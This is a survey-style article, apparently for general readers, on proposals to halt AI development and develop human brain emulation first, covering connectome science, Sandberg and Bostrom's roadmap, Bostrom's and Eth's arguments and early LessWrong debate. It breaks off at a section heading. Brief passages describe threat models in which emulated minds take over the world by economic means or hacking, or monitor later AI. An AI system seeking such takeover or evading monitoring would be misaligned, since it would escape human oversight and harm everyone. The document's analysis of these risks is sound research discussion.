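# Proposals to pause AI and develop human brain emulation first

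## Brain emulation, AI moratoria and the argument that joins them

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce a particular brain in software, closely enough that the software thinks and acts as that brain would. Nobody has yet done this, even for a worm. An AI moratorium, or pause, is an enforced halt on training more capable AI systems. Neuroscientists write most of the literature on emulation, and people concerned with AI policy write most of the literature on pauses. A few writers on AI risk have combined the two into a plan in which governments stop the development of machine-learned AI, scientists use the time to copy human minds into computers, and the copied people help deal with the danger that prompted the pause.

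### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of physical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

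Much of the safety case depends on this distinction. Anyone who expects a copied person to keep the original's scruples is assuming that the copy behaves as it does for the same reasons as the original, and good imitation alone does not ensure that.

To make an emulation, researchers scan a brain, translate the scans into a model and run the model. Technicians first chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope, which destroys the brain. Software then lines up the images, traces each neuron through them and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. People correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. It does not show how strongly or how fast each connection acts, so to build a model, modellers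 have to take those numbers from recordings of living brains or infer them from structure. Finally, a computer runs the model forward in time, which also requires a body and surroundings, real or simulated, for the model to sense and act on.

The fruit fly shows how simple a translation can be. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, treat each neuron as a single point whose voltage v obeys

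τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike changes g in a connected neuron by 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between the two. The predicted transmitter determines whether g rises or falls. The 0.275 is the only number that the model's original builders tuned. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the survey (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), says that an emulation must have at least nearly all of the neurons, an accurate connectome, diverse cell types and activity on the timescale of single spikes. The fly model arguably fails the requirement for diverse cell types because all its neurons share the same constants.

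De novo AI is AI that engineers design or train from scratch, such as today's large language models, which learn from human writing but are not modeled on a brain. Neuromorphic AI uses mechanisms from the brain, such as a learning rule, without copying any particular person's brain. The careers charity 80,000 Hours warns in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that people could learn enough neuroscience from data gathered for emulation to build neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom considers less safe than other kinds of AI. Brain-computer interfaces connect a living brain to a machine without copying the brain. Neuralink's implant, for example, has 1,024 electrodes, which reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

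### Where the science stands in 2026

The largest complete connectomes belong to fruit flies. Two of them cover an adult's entire brain and nerve cord, one from a female and one from a male. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the male map, which was made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners and has about 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. In October 2026 Minnick and colleagues ran the female's wiring, untrained, in a simulated body, and the fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, it reached 18 per cent. A month later *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt the simulation and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule that used only one number from the network. Minnick and colleagues had described the rule openly, and one of their tests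 supports this finding. When they deleted the fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, it found no sources, but when they then set the missing number by hand, it found every source in the arena. In Muñoz Arias's simulations, the wiring extends the proboscis to sugar and resists a push on a leg joint, but holding the body upright, coordinating six legs and stabilising flight each required an added engineered controller.

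The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly, and makes up roughly 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. No model covers a whole mouse brain either. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of visual cortex from the Allen Institute in Seattle, with about 52,000 detailed neurons. Its builders tuned it to fire like real cortex, but a later team still found mismatches with electrode recordings and had to adjust the connections. Another model learned from 900 minutes of recordings to predict how individual neurons respond to films the mouse has not seen. It is a simulation by the definition above, because it learned from neural activity rather than wiring.

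The human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as the mouse's. Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of it, or 0.00007 per cent, in enough detail to see synapses, and the original release included 104 proofread cells out of some 16,000. Imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take around 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Computing power is the lesser obstacle. One team has already simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, though it estimated the wiring from brain scans and the simulation ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Turning a scan into a working model is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain, so modellers would have to infer each cell's behaviour from its structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably in any animal. Stanford researchers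 plan instead to build a human "digital twin" by training a model on five years of new data, as The Transmitter reported in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), though there are doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Such a model seems closer to a simulation than to an emulation.

### How a halt might end

Proposals to halt AI differ most in what ends the halt. A fixed-term pause ends on a set date. The best-known request for one is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An indefinite moratorium has no end date or stated test for lifting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, asked for one in *Time* magazine that month. A conditional ban lasts until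 something specified happens. Signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want a ban on superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it.

A six-month moratorium on AI is too short to develop brain emulation first. A fixed term could work if it ran for decades, but whoever set it would have to guess how long an unprecedented project would take. Lifting the moratorium only once emulation is achieved avoids that guess but creates two other problems. The moratorium would never end if emulation proved infeasible, and anyone who wanted AI sooner would have a motive to declare a poor emulation good enough.

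### The joint argument

Written out, the case for doing both has five premises:

1. De novo AI is too dangerous to build now.
2. Governments can achieve a halt and hold it.
3. Scientists can finish emulation before the halt ends.
4. Emulated people would be safer than de novo AI.
5. Emulated people could then do something that ends the danger.

The claim that de novo AI is too dangerous usually rests on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. Advocates of a halt think nobody knows how to do this for a system much more capable than its makers. Someone can agree that the risk is serious and still reject the claim, either because waiting also does harm, for instance by leaving diseases uncured, or because researchers may learn how to align powerful systems only by building them.

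Together, the premises about the halt and about finishing emulation require the halt to outlast the project. Shortening the project would therefore make the halt easier to sustain politically. There is room to shorten it, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The cost of mapping has also fallen, from about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But at $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and even at $1 it would cost $86 billion. For a mouse brain, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Enough money might solve the mapping problem, but it is less clear that it would produce a method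 for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which is needed to turn the scans into a working emulation.

Much of the fall in cost came from AI that traces neurons through brain images, so whoever drafts the moratorium must decide how much further emulation researchers may improve such tools.

80,000 Hours gives the usual reasons for thinking emulated people would be safer: people have long experience of human minds, and a copy of an entire brain would probably start out with motives similar to the original's. It also notes that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that their motives may not survive in such an alien setting. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, are more doubtful. They argue that a naive copy reproduces the brain's faults along with its strengths. Choosing an admirable person as the template (they suggest Gandhi) does not solve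 the problem, because the copy will have different experiences from the original, and even genetically identical twins can lead very different lives. A copy that gets physical details wrong may also behave in ways nobody intended. They would rather identify particular good properties of the brain, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and build those into AI.

None of this quite refutes the premise, which is only that a flawed copy of a known person is a better bet than a capable system whose motives nobody knows. The premise looks weakest for low-fidelity emulation, in which modellers use machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data, because the filled-in parts bring back some of the uncertainty about motives that made de novo AI frightening.

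The argument assumes that emulated people could end the danger from AI. Existing would not be enough; they would have to solve alignment, make the halt permanent, or find some other way out. Advocates can point out that a computer could run many copies of an emulated researcher, each working faster than a biological human, so that decades of work might fit into a few years. 80,000 Hours warns that fast, copyable minds are themselves a dangerous technology, and that they may still be less capable than de novo AI, in which case somebody may build the AI anyway. Humanity would then have gone through two dangerous transitions where it might have had one.

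The argument requires all five premises to be true. If a reader gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 17 per cent. An advocate can accept that figure and still favour the plan if the alternatives look worse. But a failed attempt could do harm, because a halt that collapses halfway might leave the world with enough brain data to build neuromorphic AI and no emulated people to help.

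### Why each half needs the other

Without a halt, emulation will probably come too late to precede advanced AI. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that models of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade for at most a few hundred million dollars, and it puts the cost of human emulation at more than $10 billion, on the scale of CERN. Most forecasts for AI are nearer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of these forecasts for the research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends put it in the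 2030s, and some heads of AI laboratories expect it within one to four years. The slowest of the main estimates, a median of 2047 from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, would leave emulation about two decades, and forecasts have been moving earlier. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, considers whether emulation could matter at all on such a schedule.

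A halt to AI development needs a way to end. When a fixed-term pause expires, developers can resume their work, and the danger will be the same unless somebody has used the time to reduce it. An indefinite moratorium must be enforced for as long as people have computers, and enforcement probably gets harder as cheaper chips and better algorithms allow more groups to carry out a forbidden training run. A conditional ban can end as planned only if somebody is able to meet the condition.

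A moratorium on AI needs some way to end, and emulated researchers who solve alignment are one possibility. Ordinary researchers might also solve it given enough decades, or genetic or medical enhancement of human intelligence might produce more capable researchers. Emulation depends more heavily on the moratorium. Without one, the only apparent way for emulation to arrive before advanced AI is for neuroscience to progress far faster than it has so far.

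### Who asks for what

Few authors have called for both halting AI and developing human brain emulation. The clearest examples are Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have argued for pursuing emulation instead of AI.

A larger group wants emulation to be developed faster, but its case does not depend on halting AI. It includes David Dalrymple, who has a plan for a human emulation within ten years, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies and has held workshops on emulation since 2023. It also includes Zanichelli and colleagues, who want new research organisations and long-term funding. They mention easier alignment as one motive among several and do not address social questions.

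Other authors call for a halt and name emulation, or smarter humans generally, as one way out of it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, does this, so the two appear in both groups, depending on the text. 80,000 Hours does not fit on this list because it assesses emulation without calling for it and is unsure whether speeding it up would be good overall.

Most proposals can be sorted by whether the author would still want emulation if nobody halted AI, and whether the author would still want the halt if emulation proved impossible. The answers determine which objections matter. Good evidence that emulation is fifty years away would defeat a plan to finish it before AI arrives. For someone who would keep the halt regardless, the same evidence would mean a longer halt or another way to end it.

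## Sandberg and Bostrom: the 2008 roadmap and Superintelligence

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described what it would take to emulate a human brain. Six years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether the world would be safer if emulation arrived before AI, but did not take a side. Neither work calls for a halt to AI, though people who want one have drawn on both.

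### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It gave several reasons to care about emulation, but protection from AI was not among them. Emulation would help neuroscientists understand the brain, copyable workers could transform the economy, and people might live on as software. The roadmap also counted neuromorphic engineering, built on partial results from brain research, as a benefit, though Bostrom later treated it as one of the main dangers of pursuing emulation.

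Sandberg and Bostrom also formally distinguish simulation from emulation. Suppose a brain's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is its input, and it produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own state X and rule F simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so even an excellent copy would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a copy may behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original could have behaved.

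Brain emulation depends on an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that modellers can stop at some level of detail and ignore everything finer. Someone emulating an old computer can copy its logic operations without simulating the electric currents underneath, because small changes in the currents don't affect the logic. With turbulent water, predicting the large movements requires simulating the small ones too. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, emulation is infeasible.

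Nobody knew in 2008 what that level was, and nobody knows now. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven candidates, from whole functional modules of the mind down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two people thought coarser models might be enough, and two others thought the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. The fruit fly model that Minnick and colleagues ran in 2026, which treats each neuron as a single point that fires and resets, is at level 4.

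For eight of the eleven levels the roadmap has estimates of the computing needed to run one human brain in real time, and of the first year in which $1 million would buy it. Five of the eight appear here:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, slower trend | Year, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing of each neuron, changing state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
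| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The level 5 figure comes from 10¹⁵ compartments (small pieces of neurons), each needing about 1,000 operations per time step, with 10,000 steps a second. The dates depend on how fast computing gets cheaper. The amount of computing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years on the faster trend, taken from supercomputers, and every 6.4 years on the slower one, taken from ordinary computers. Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the work by 10,000, which adds about 14 years on the faster trend and 26 on the slower. A billion-dollar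 budget buys a thousand times as much computing as a million-dollar one, which makes the dates 11 years earlier on the faster trend and 19 on the slower.

From this Sandberg and Bostrom drew what they called a rough conclusion, that full human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. On a budget of $1 million, that holds only on the faster trend, while with $1 billion it also holds on the slower one, by about a year. These dates are for computing power alone and assume that somebody has a model to run. The faster trend also looks optimistic in hindsight, since the later simulation of 86 billion neurons ran far slower than real time.

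Sandberg and Bostrom thought microscopes needed only a modest gain in resolution. Automating the scanning and image processing would be harder, and working out what neurons and synapses do from how they look would take "a research push". They expected computing power and the money for large scanning facilities to be the most likely constraints on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, writing in 2025, nearly reverse this, treating computing as the lesser obstacle and the step from scan to working model as the hard one. Sandberg and Bostrom also saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, but nobody has completed one in the eighteen years since.

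Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who had attended the workshop, said in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, that those involved largely agreed the document was not a roadmap, because it laid out no concrete plan. It dealt almost entirely with capturing the brain's structure and left aside "system identification", the problem of finding out how an unknown component behaves. This criticism is a little harsh, since Sandberg and Bostrom called their text a first draft and listed as a main uncertainty how much of a neuron's function a scan could reveal. To settle that question, they suggested imaging a neural system whose function is already known and testing which ways of interpreting the images recover that function.

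Sandberg and Bostrom also proposed a good test of the finished emulation, which is to train an animal, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation still responds as the animal had learned to. Anyone who plans to rely on an emulated person's character should want to see animal emulations pass that test many times first.

### Where 2064 comes from

The often-quoted median date of 2064 for human emulation comes from a model that Sandberg built alone in 2014, though some credit it to the roadmap. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, distinguished the model from the roadmap in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). Her summary of the book's chapter on emulation puts the necessary technologies "very roughly" at mid-century, much like the roadmap.

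Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made 100,000 random scenarios and recorded when emulation arrived in each. It arrives when the last of its ingredients does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For hardware, the program randomly picks a level of detail centred on detailed electrophysiology, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the falling cost of computing that eventually flattens out. For scanning, it picks a date within 30 years for serious research to begin, then adds about 10 years, give or take 10. For neuroscience, it uses the same start date but a much wider spread of durations, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate how long an open-ended scientific problem takes.

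Among the scenarios in which emulation arrives, only 2.4 per cent have it before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. These figures exclude the fifth of all scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough. Including them puts the median somewhere between 2064 and 2080. Sandberg warned against taking the one-fifth figure as a serious bound, and he assumed throughout that scientists can find some way to turn scans into models.

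The result also depends heavily on the choice of computing data and the curve used. With an older dataset, the median among successes is 2059, but 51 per cent of scenarios never succeed, so there is no overall median. With a plain exponential curve instead of one that levels off, the median is 2115, because that curve doesn't capture the speed-up in computing after 2000. Sandberg said the model was in many ways just a combination of his own guesses. It is useful for seeing which guesses matter, but its date shifts by half a century with the choice of curve, which makes it a weak basis for a plan.

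Taken at face value, the model's forecast would still discourage anyone hoping to hold AI back until emulation is ready. A halt starting in 2026 would have to last 38 years to reach the median and 54 to reach the three-quarter mark. A well-funded programme could do better, because it could begin serious research immediately, whereas the model leaves the start to chance. But it would do little to speed up hardware, which arrives last in 56 per cent of the scenarios. If governments enforced a halt on AI by restricting advanced chips, they might delay emulation as well. How much this matters depends on whether Zanichelli and colleagues are right that computing is no longer the main problem.

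### Bostrom's case for emulation first, and his doubts

In the strategy chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three ways emulation might be safer than de novo AI. Grace goes through them in a guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 27* (2015).

One possible advantage of emulations is that people would better understand their abilities. People know roughly what a clever human can and cannot do, so the first emulations should be less surprising than a machine with an unfamiliar mix of abilities. Bostrom cautions that this knowledge covers only unmodified emulations and would be much less useful once somebody altered them, for instance to make them smarter. Engineers can also design an AI to be understandable, whereas the brain did not evolve to be.

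An emulation would inherit human values, so nobody would have to write them down. But Bostrom thinks that preserving a person's values may require a more faithful copy than producing a useful worker does. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he wrote that technicians would probably reach "a distorted human-ish mind" before they could make a copy with the original's beliefs, desires and personality intact. Under the roadmap's success criteria, an emulation can display the full range of human behaviour and learning without resembling any particular person. Such an emulation could presumably do a job, so a company would have little commercial reason to keep improving fidelity until the copy also had the original person's moral values.

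Even a perfect copy would carry over human nature, and Bostrom isn't sure that human nature is a good template. In the book's chapter *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, he says more generally that people today very likely have grave moral errors of their own, recalling that Parisians once burned cats for entertainment and that the American South practised slavery with the full support of law and custom. This problem seems to apply to every route to powerful machines, since the people who design an AI are no better than the people who might be scanned. It counts against emulation only if there is a way to give an AI better values than humans now have.

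The last supposed advantage is a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Emulations might run inefficiently, leaving less spare hardware for them to expand into, or they might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Bostrom finds it unclear that either would slow the takeoff. He adds that a slower takeoff gives people more time to react but also makes it more likely that several rival powers end up with the technology, and he thinks such competition is bad for safety.

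Grace is even more sceptical about a slow takeoff, because emulation copies a finished design and need not advance by small improvements. A comment under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares developing emulation to picking the lock on another civilisation's store of nanotechnology, where years of better lock-picks produce no nanotechnology until the door opens.

To put rough numbers on this worry, Sandberg modelled how many emulations $1 million would run on the day the technology arrives. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is one at most. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers will have improved in the meantime, and the number can be in the thousands or, in the upper quarter of cases, several billion. Sandberg was unsure how much to believe the extreme cases. He and Peter Eckersley argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation is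 probably safer if it comes sooner, while computers are slow enough to make its effects gradual. They also warned that poor computer security could let emulation upset the balance of power between states, because whoever steals computing time gains a workforce or an army.

This is awkward for a plan that depends on a long halt to AI development. If chips keep improving for forty years while neuroscientists finish their work, there might be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies of the first emulation. People who advocate emulation as a way to avoid AI risk want many fast copies of good researchers, so their plan needs something that Eckersley and Sandberg consider a hazard. Limits on chips would make emulation arrive more gradually, but also later.

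### Neuromorphic AI and the second transition

Those are doubts about whether emulation has the advantages people claim for it. Bostrom also sees two costs that remain even if it does.

Bostrom warns in The Conversation that a push for emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before researchers could make even a crude emulation. Engineers might need only a few principles of how the cortex learns, which they could put into a program without the biological detail. Bostrom dislikes this route because it can succeed while its builders only half understand what they have built. He compares it to passing an exam by copying a classmate, whereas working from mathematical first principles would force the programmers to learn the subject. The builders would lack the deep understanding he hopes for in de novo AI, and the system would lack the complete human motives he hopes for in emulation.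 Some later critics argue that partial progress toward emulation does the most harm.

The other drawback is that emulation does not remove the need to deal with AI. A brain-like architecture has limits that a designed one need not have, so somebody will probably build de novo AI later, creating a second dangerous transition. Grace's guide, *Superintelligence 27*, gives Bostrom's reasons for thinking AI would be less dangerous by then. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds in charge of it, and a smaller gap in ability probably makes control easier. Emulations smarter than ordinary humans might also make better decisions. Finally, the group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without rivals close behind.

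According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that it is "unclear" whether it reduces the total risk once a second transition is added. He says promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic about humans solving the control problem (keeping a superintelligence safe and useful) and less worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and competition among several powers. It also looks better if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, presumably because a modest push could then change which comes first. As of 2026, AI is too far ahead for a modest push to change the order.

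Bostrom did not ask for a pause on AI in 2014. In Superintelligence he favored differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. In his Conversation article he called it "perhaps the most attractive path" to improve human biological intelligence first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He accepted that smarter people would build superintelligence sooner, but still thought the tradeoff worthwhile.

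### A worked comparison

Bostrom's verdict depends on the total risk of developing emulation and then AI, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that building de novo AI directly carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries a 10 per cent risk and the later move to AI, with emulated people in charge of it, carries a 15 per cent risk. The probability of avoiding catastrophe at both steps is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the total risk on the emulation path is 23.5 per cent. That is barely lower than the risk of building AI directly, even though each step is much safer on its own.

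Now add neuromorphic AI. Let s be the probability that a push for emulation produces it first, at a risk of 40 per cent. The risk of trying for emulation is then

0.235(1 − s) + 0.40s = 0.235 + 0.165s

This exceeds 25 per cent when s is greater than 0.015/0.165, or about 9 per cent. On these numbers, the attempt is a mistake if the chance of a spillover is even one in ten. Bostrom thought a spillover was probable.

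If a halt covers neuromorphic AI as well as de novo AI and is perfectly enforced, s no longer matters and the risk returns to 23.5 per cent. If inspectors stop only four out of five neuromorphic projects while emulation work continues, the break-even value of s rises from 9 per cent to about 45 per cent. But a halt that covers only large training runs on ordinary machine learning could leave s unchanged, or raise it as AI engineers who can no longer do that work turn to brain data. The wording of the ban therefore matters a great deal, and it will be hard to get right because the same discovery about how neurons learn can be used in an emulation or a neuromorphic program.

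Comparing these figures with 25 per cent can mislead, because that was the risk of building AI now. If governments can hold a halt for decades, ordinary researchers can spend that time on alignment, and the risk of building AI afterwards should fall even if nobody ever emulates a brain. If it falls to 20 per cent, emulation at 23.5 per cent is the worse choice, even with perfect enforcement. Emulation would then be the better choice only if emulated people made the later transition much safer. If they cut its risk from 15 per cent to 5, for example, the total would be 14.5 per cent. So once there is a halt, the argument depends mostly on how much better emulated researchers would be at alignment than human researchers with the same number of years.

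### Eth's reply

Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that brain emulations would be a good deal better than de novo AI. He reads Bostrom as ambivalent at first but eventually leaning toward de novo AI, because humanity must face that transition anyway and might as well face only one.

Eth thinks the emulation step itself is fairly safe. Brains tolerate small errors, so a slightly faulty copy might still work, and psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, which nobody can yet do for a machine with an alien mind. He also argues that a single emulation could not take over the world, because none of the seven billion people with similar abilities had done so. This argument holds only while emulations are few and slow, and the upper end of Sandberg's model allows for billions of them working together.

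Most of Eth's case concerns the second transition. He expects people to choose unusually able and ethical candidates for scanning, at least at first, while the public is paying attention. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations could think about a thousand times faster than humans. That speed would also let them supply far more of the examples and feedback from which an AI could learn human values. If a team of these emulations could not build AI safely, he says, biological humans would be even less likely to.

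He adds that a well-coordinated group drawn from many cultures would begin to embody "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. This comparison is too generous to the emulations. As Bostrom explains in *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, the proposal was partly meant to stop a small group of programmers from deciding everyone's future. A team of emulations would also be a small group, and someone would have to choose its members.

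Eth himself sees a different weakness. In the world Hanson predicts, people copy the emulations that are profitable, whether or not they are kind. Hanson expects these emulations to be smart, careful and law-abiding, which would help. But he also expects fierce competition, and Eth concedes that this might lead firms to skip safeguards when they build AI.

Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the options, and proposes making it less likely by speeding up work on nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record many chemical and electrical signals inside a living brain. He thinks emulation needs these probes because a lot of the brain's computation happens within single cells and synapses, and microscopy of dead tissue cannot show that activity. Better probes should help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, whose designers can probably do without them because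 they only need general principles and can invent the rest.

Probes would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with de novo AI, but Eth argues that they are more likely to change the order in which emulation and neuromorphic AI arrive. Those two draw on the same science, so they will probably become possible at about the same time, while de novo AI could come much earlier or later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that neuromorphic AI would arrive three years before emulation and twenty years after de novo AI. If probes helped emulation gain five years on neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI gain five years on de novo AI, emulation would arrive two years before neuromorphic AI, which would still arrive fifteen years after de novo AI.

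This argument is stronger if de novo AI is halted. In 2026 de novo AI is so far ahead that better probes would not change which kind of AI comes first. If governments stopped it, emulation would be competing only with neuromorphic AI, and a technology that favoured emulation would be very valuable. But it is unclear whether probes would favour it. A device that shows every synapse at work in a living brain would also be the best instrument yet for discovering the principles that neuromorphic engineers want. And if emulation requires recording on that scale in living people, its prospects are poor, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect that to remain impossible.

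Eth made an early and unusually full argument for putting emulation first, but he also argued against campaigning to slow or halt the dangerous technologies. He reasoned that far more people work on these technologies than on safeguards, so one more person can do more good working on safeguards. He also argued that vested interests would resist a slowdown, that researchers might come to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmism, and that if only cautious researchers stopped, careless ones would take over the work. This last objection applies much less to a ban that binds everyone than to voluntary restraint.

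### Bostrom on pauses in 2026

Bostrom has since addressed pauses directly, in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and in interviews. He favours short pauses for safety work and warns against indefinite ones. The paper considers the interests of people now alive, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He argues that everyone alive today will die without some large advance in medicine, so each year of delay means more deaths, and a considerable risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting.

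*Superintelligence 27* records Bostrom's 2014 view that anyone who cares mainly about existing people has reason to favour speed, because advanced technology might save them. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a much longer wait, because a small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh decades of delay. But by the standard Bostrom uses in 2026, emulation first is hard to defend. On Sandberg's median date, it would require a halt of nearly four decades, and many of the people the halt was meant to protect would die before it ended.

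## The Singularity Institute and LessWrong, 2010 to 2016

Before *Superintelligence* came out, people at the Singularity Institute, a small research nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were already considering emulation as a route to safe AI. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started in 2009. Few participants were counting on governments to stop AI research. They mostly hoped that emulated people would arrive before AI and then gain time for safety work, either by thinking very fast or by getting control of everyone else's research. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular on the forum, was an exception, and suggested trying to delay AI before emulation arrived.

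### Emulation as a platform

Anna Salamon gave the fullest statement of this hope in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The talk was joint work with Carl Shulman, and both were on the institute's staff at the time (MIRI, 2014). Salamon described the present state of the world as unstable. She thought it could end in human extinction, totalitarianism, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (AI improving itself until it is far beyond human ability) or a controlled one, and that any of these outcomes would last. She saw a world with emulations as another unstable stage on the way, and asked whether passing through it would make a good outcome more likely.

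Emulation would be unstable for several reasons. If human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so they will either build it or somehow end such research permanently. They could also tinker with their own brains, which Salamon compared to spaghetti code, and copy any change that happened to work onto every available computer. The copies of a single person might take over the world by economic means or by hacking. If nobody took over, competition might gradually favour emulations with useful job skills and little else that people value. Salamon therefore accepted from the start that de novo AI would probably still come after emulation, which Bostrom later counted against emulation, but emulation was supposed to provide a better starting point for building it.

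In her conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon argued that developing emulation first would probably be safer. She reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants agreed. That is weak evidence, since people who attend a Singularity Summit workshop are not a representative sample of experts. Her three reasons are more useful. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so an institution could decide whom to scan, and design rules for emulations to live under, before the first one existed. Large numbers of fast emulations could monitor later, less human AI. They would also have far more time to think per unit of computing power, which should push them toward understanding AI in theory rather than finding something that works by brute force.

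In the talk, Salamon illustrated this last reason with a joke of Yudkowsky's, the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so computers would never seem faster to them and the law would no longer hold. Even if emulations always ran at a thousand times human speed, they would live through 1,500 years for every eighteen months of progress in hardware.

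### Turning four years into four thousand

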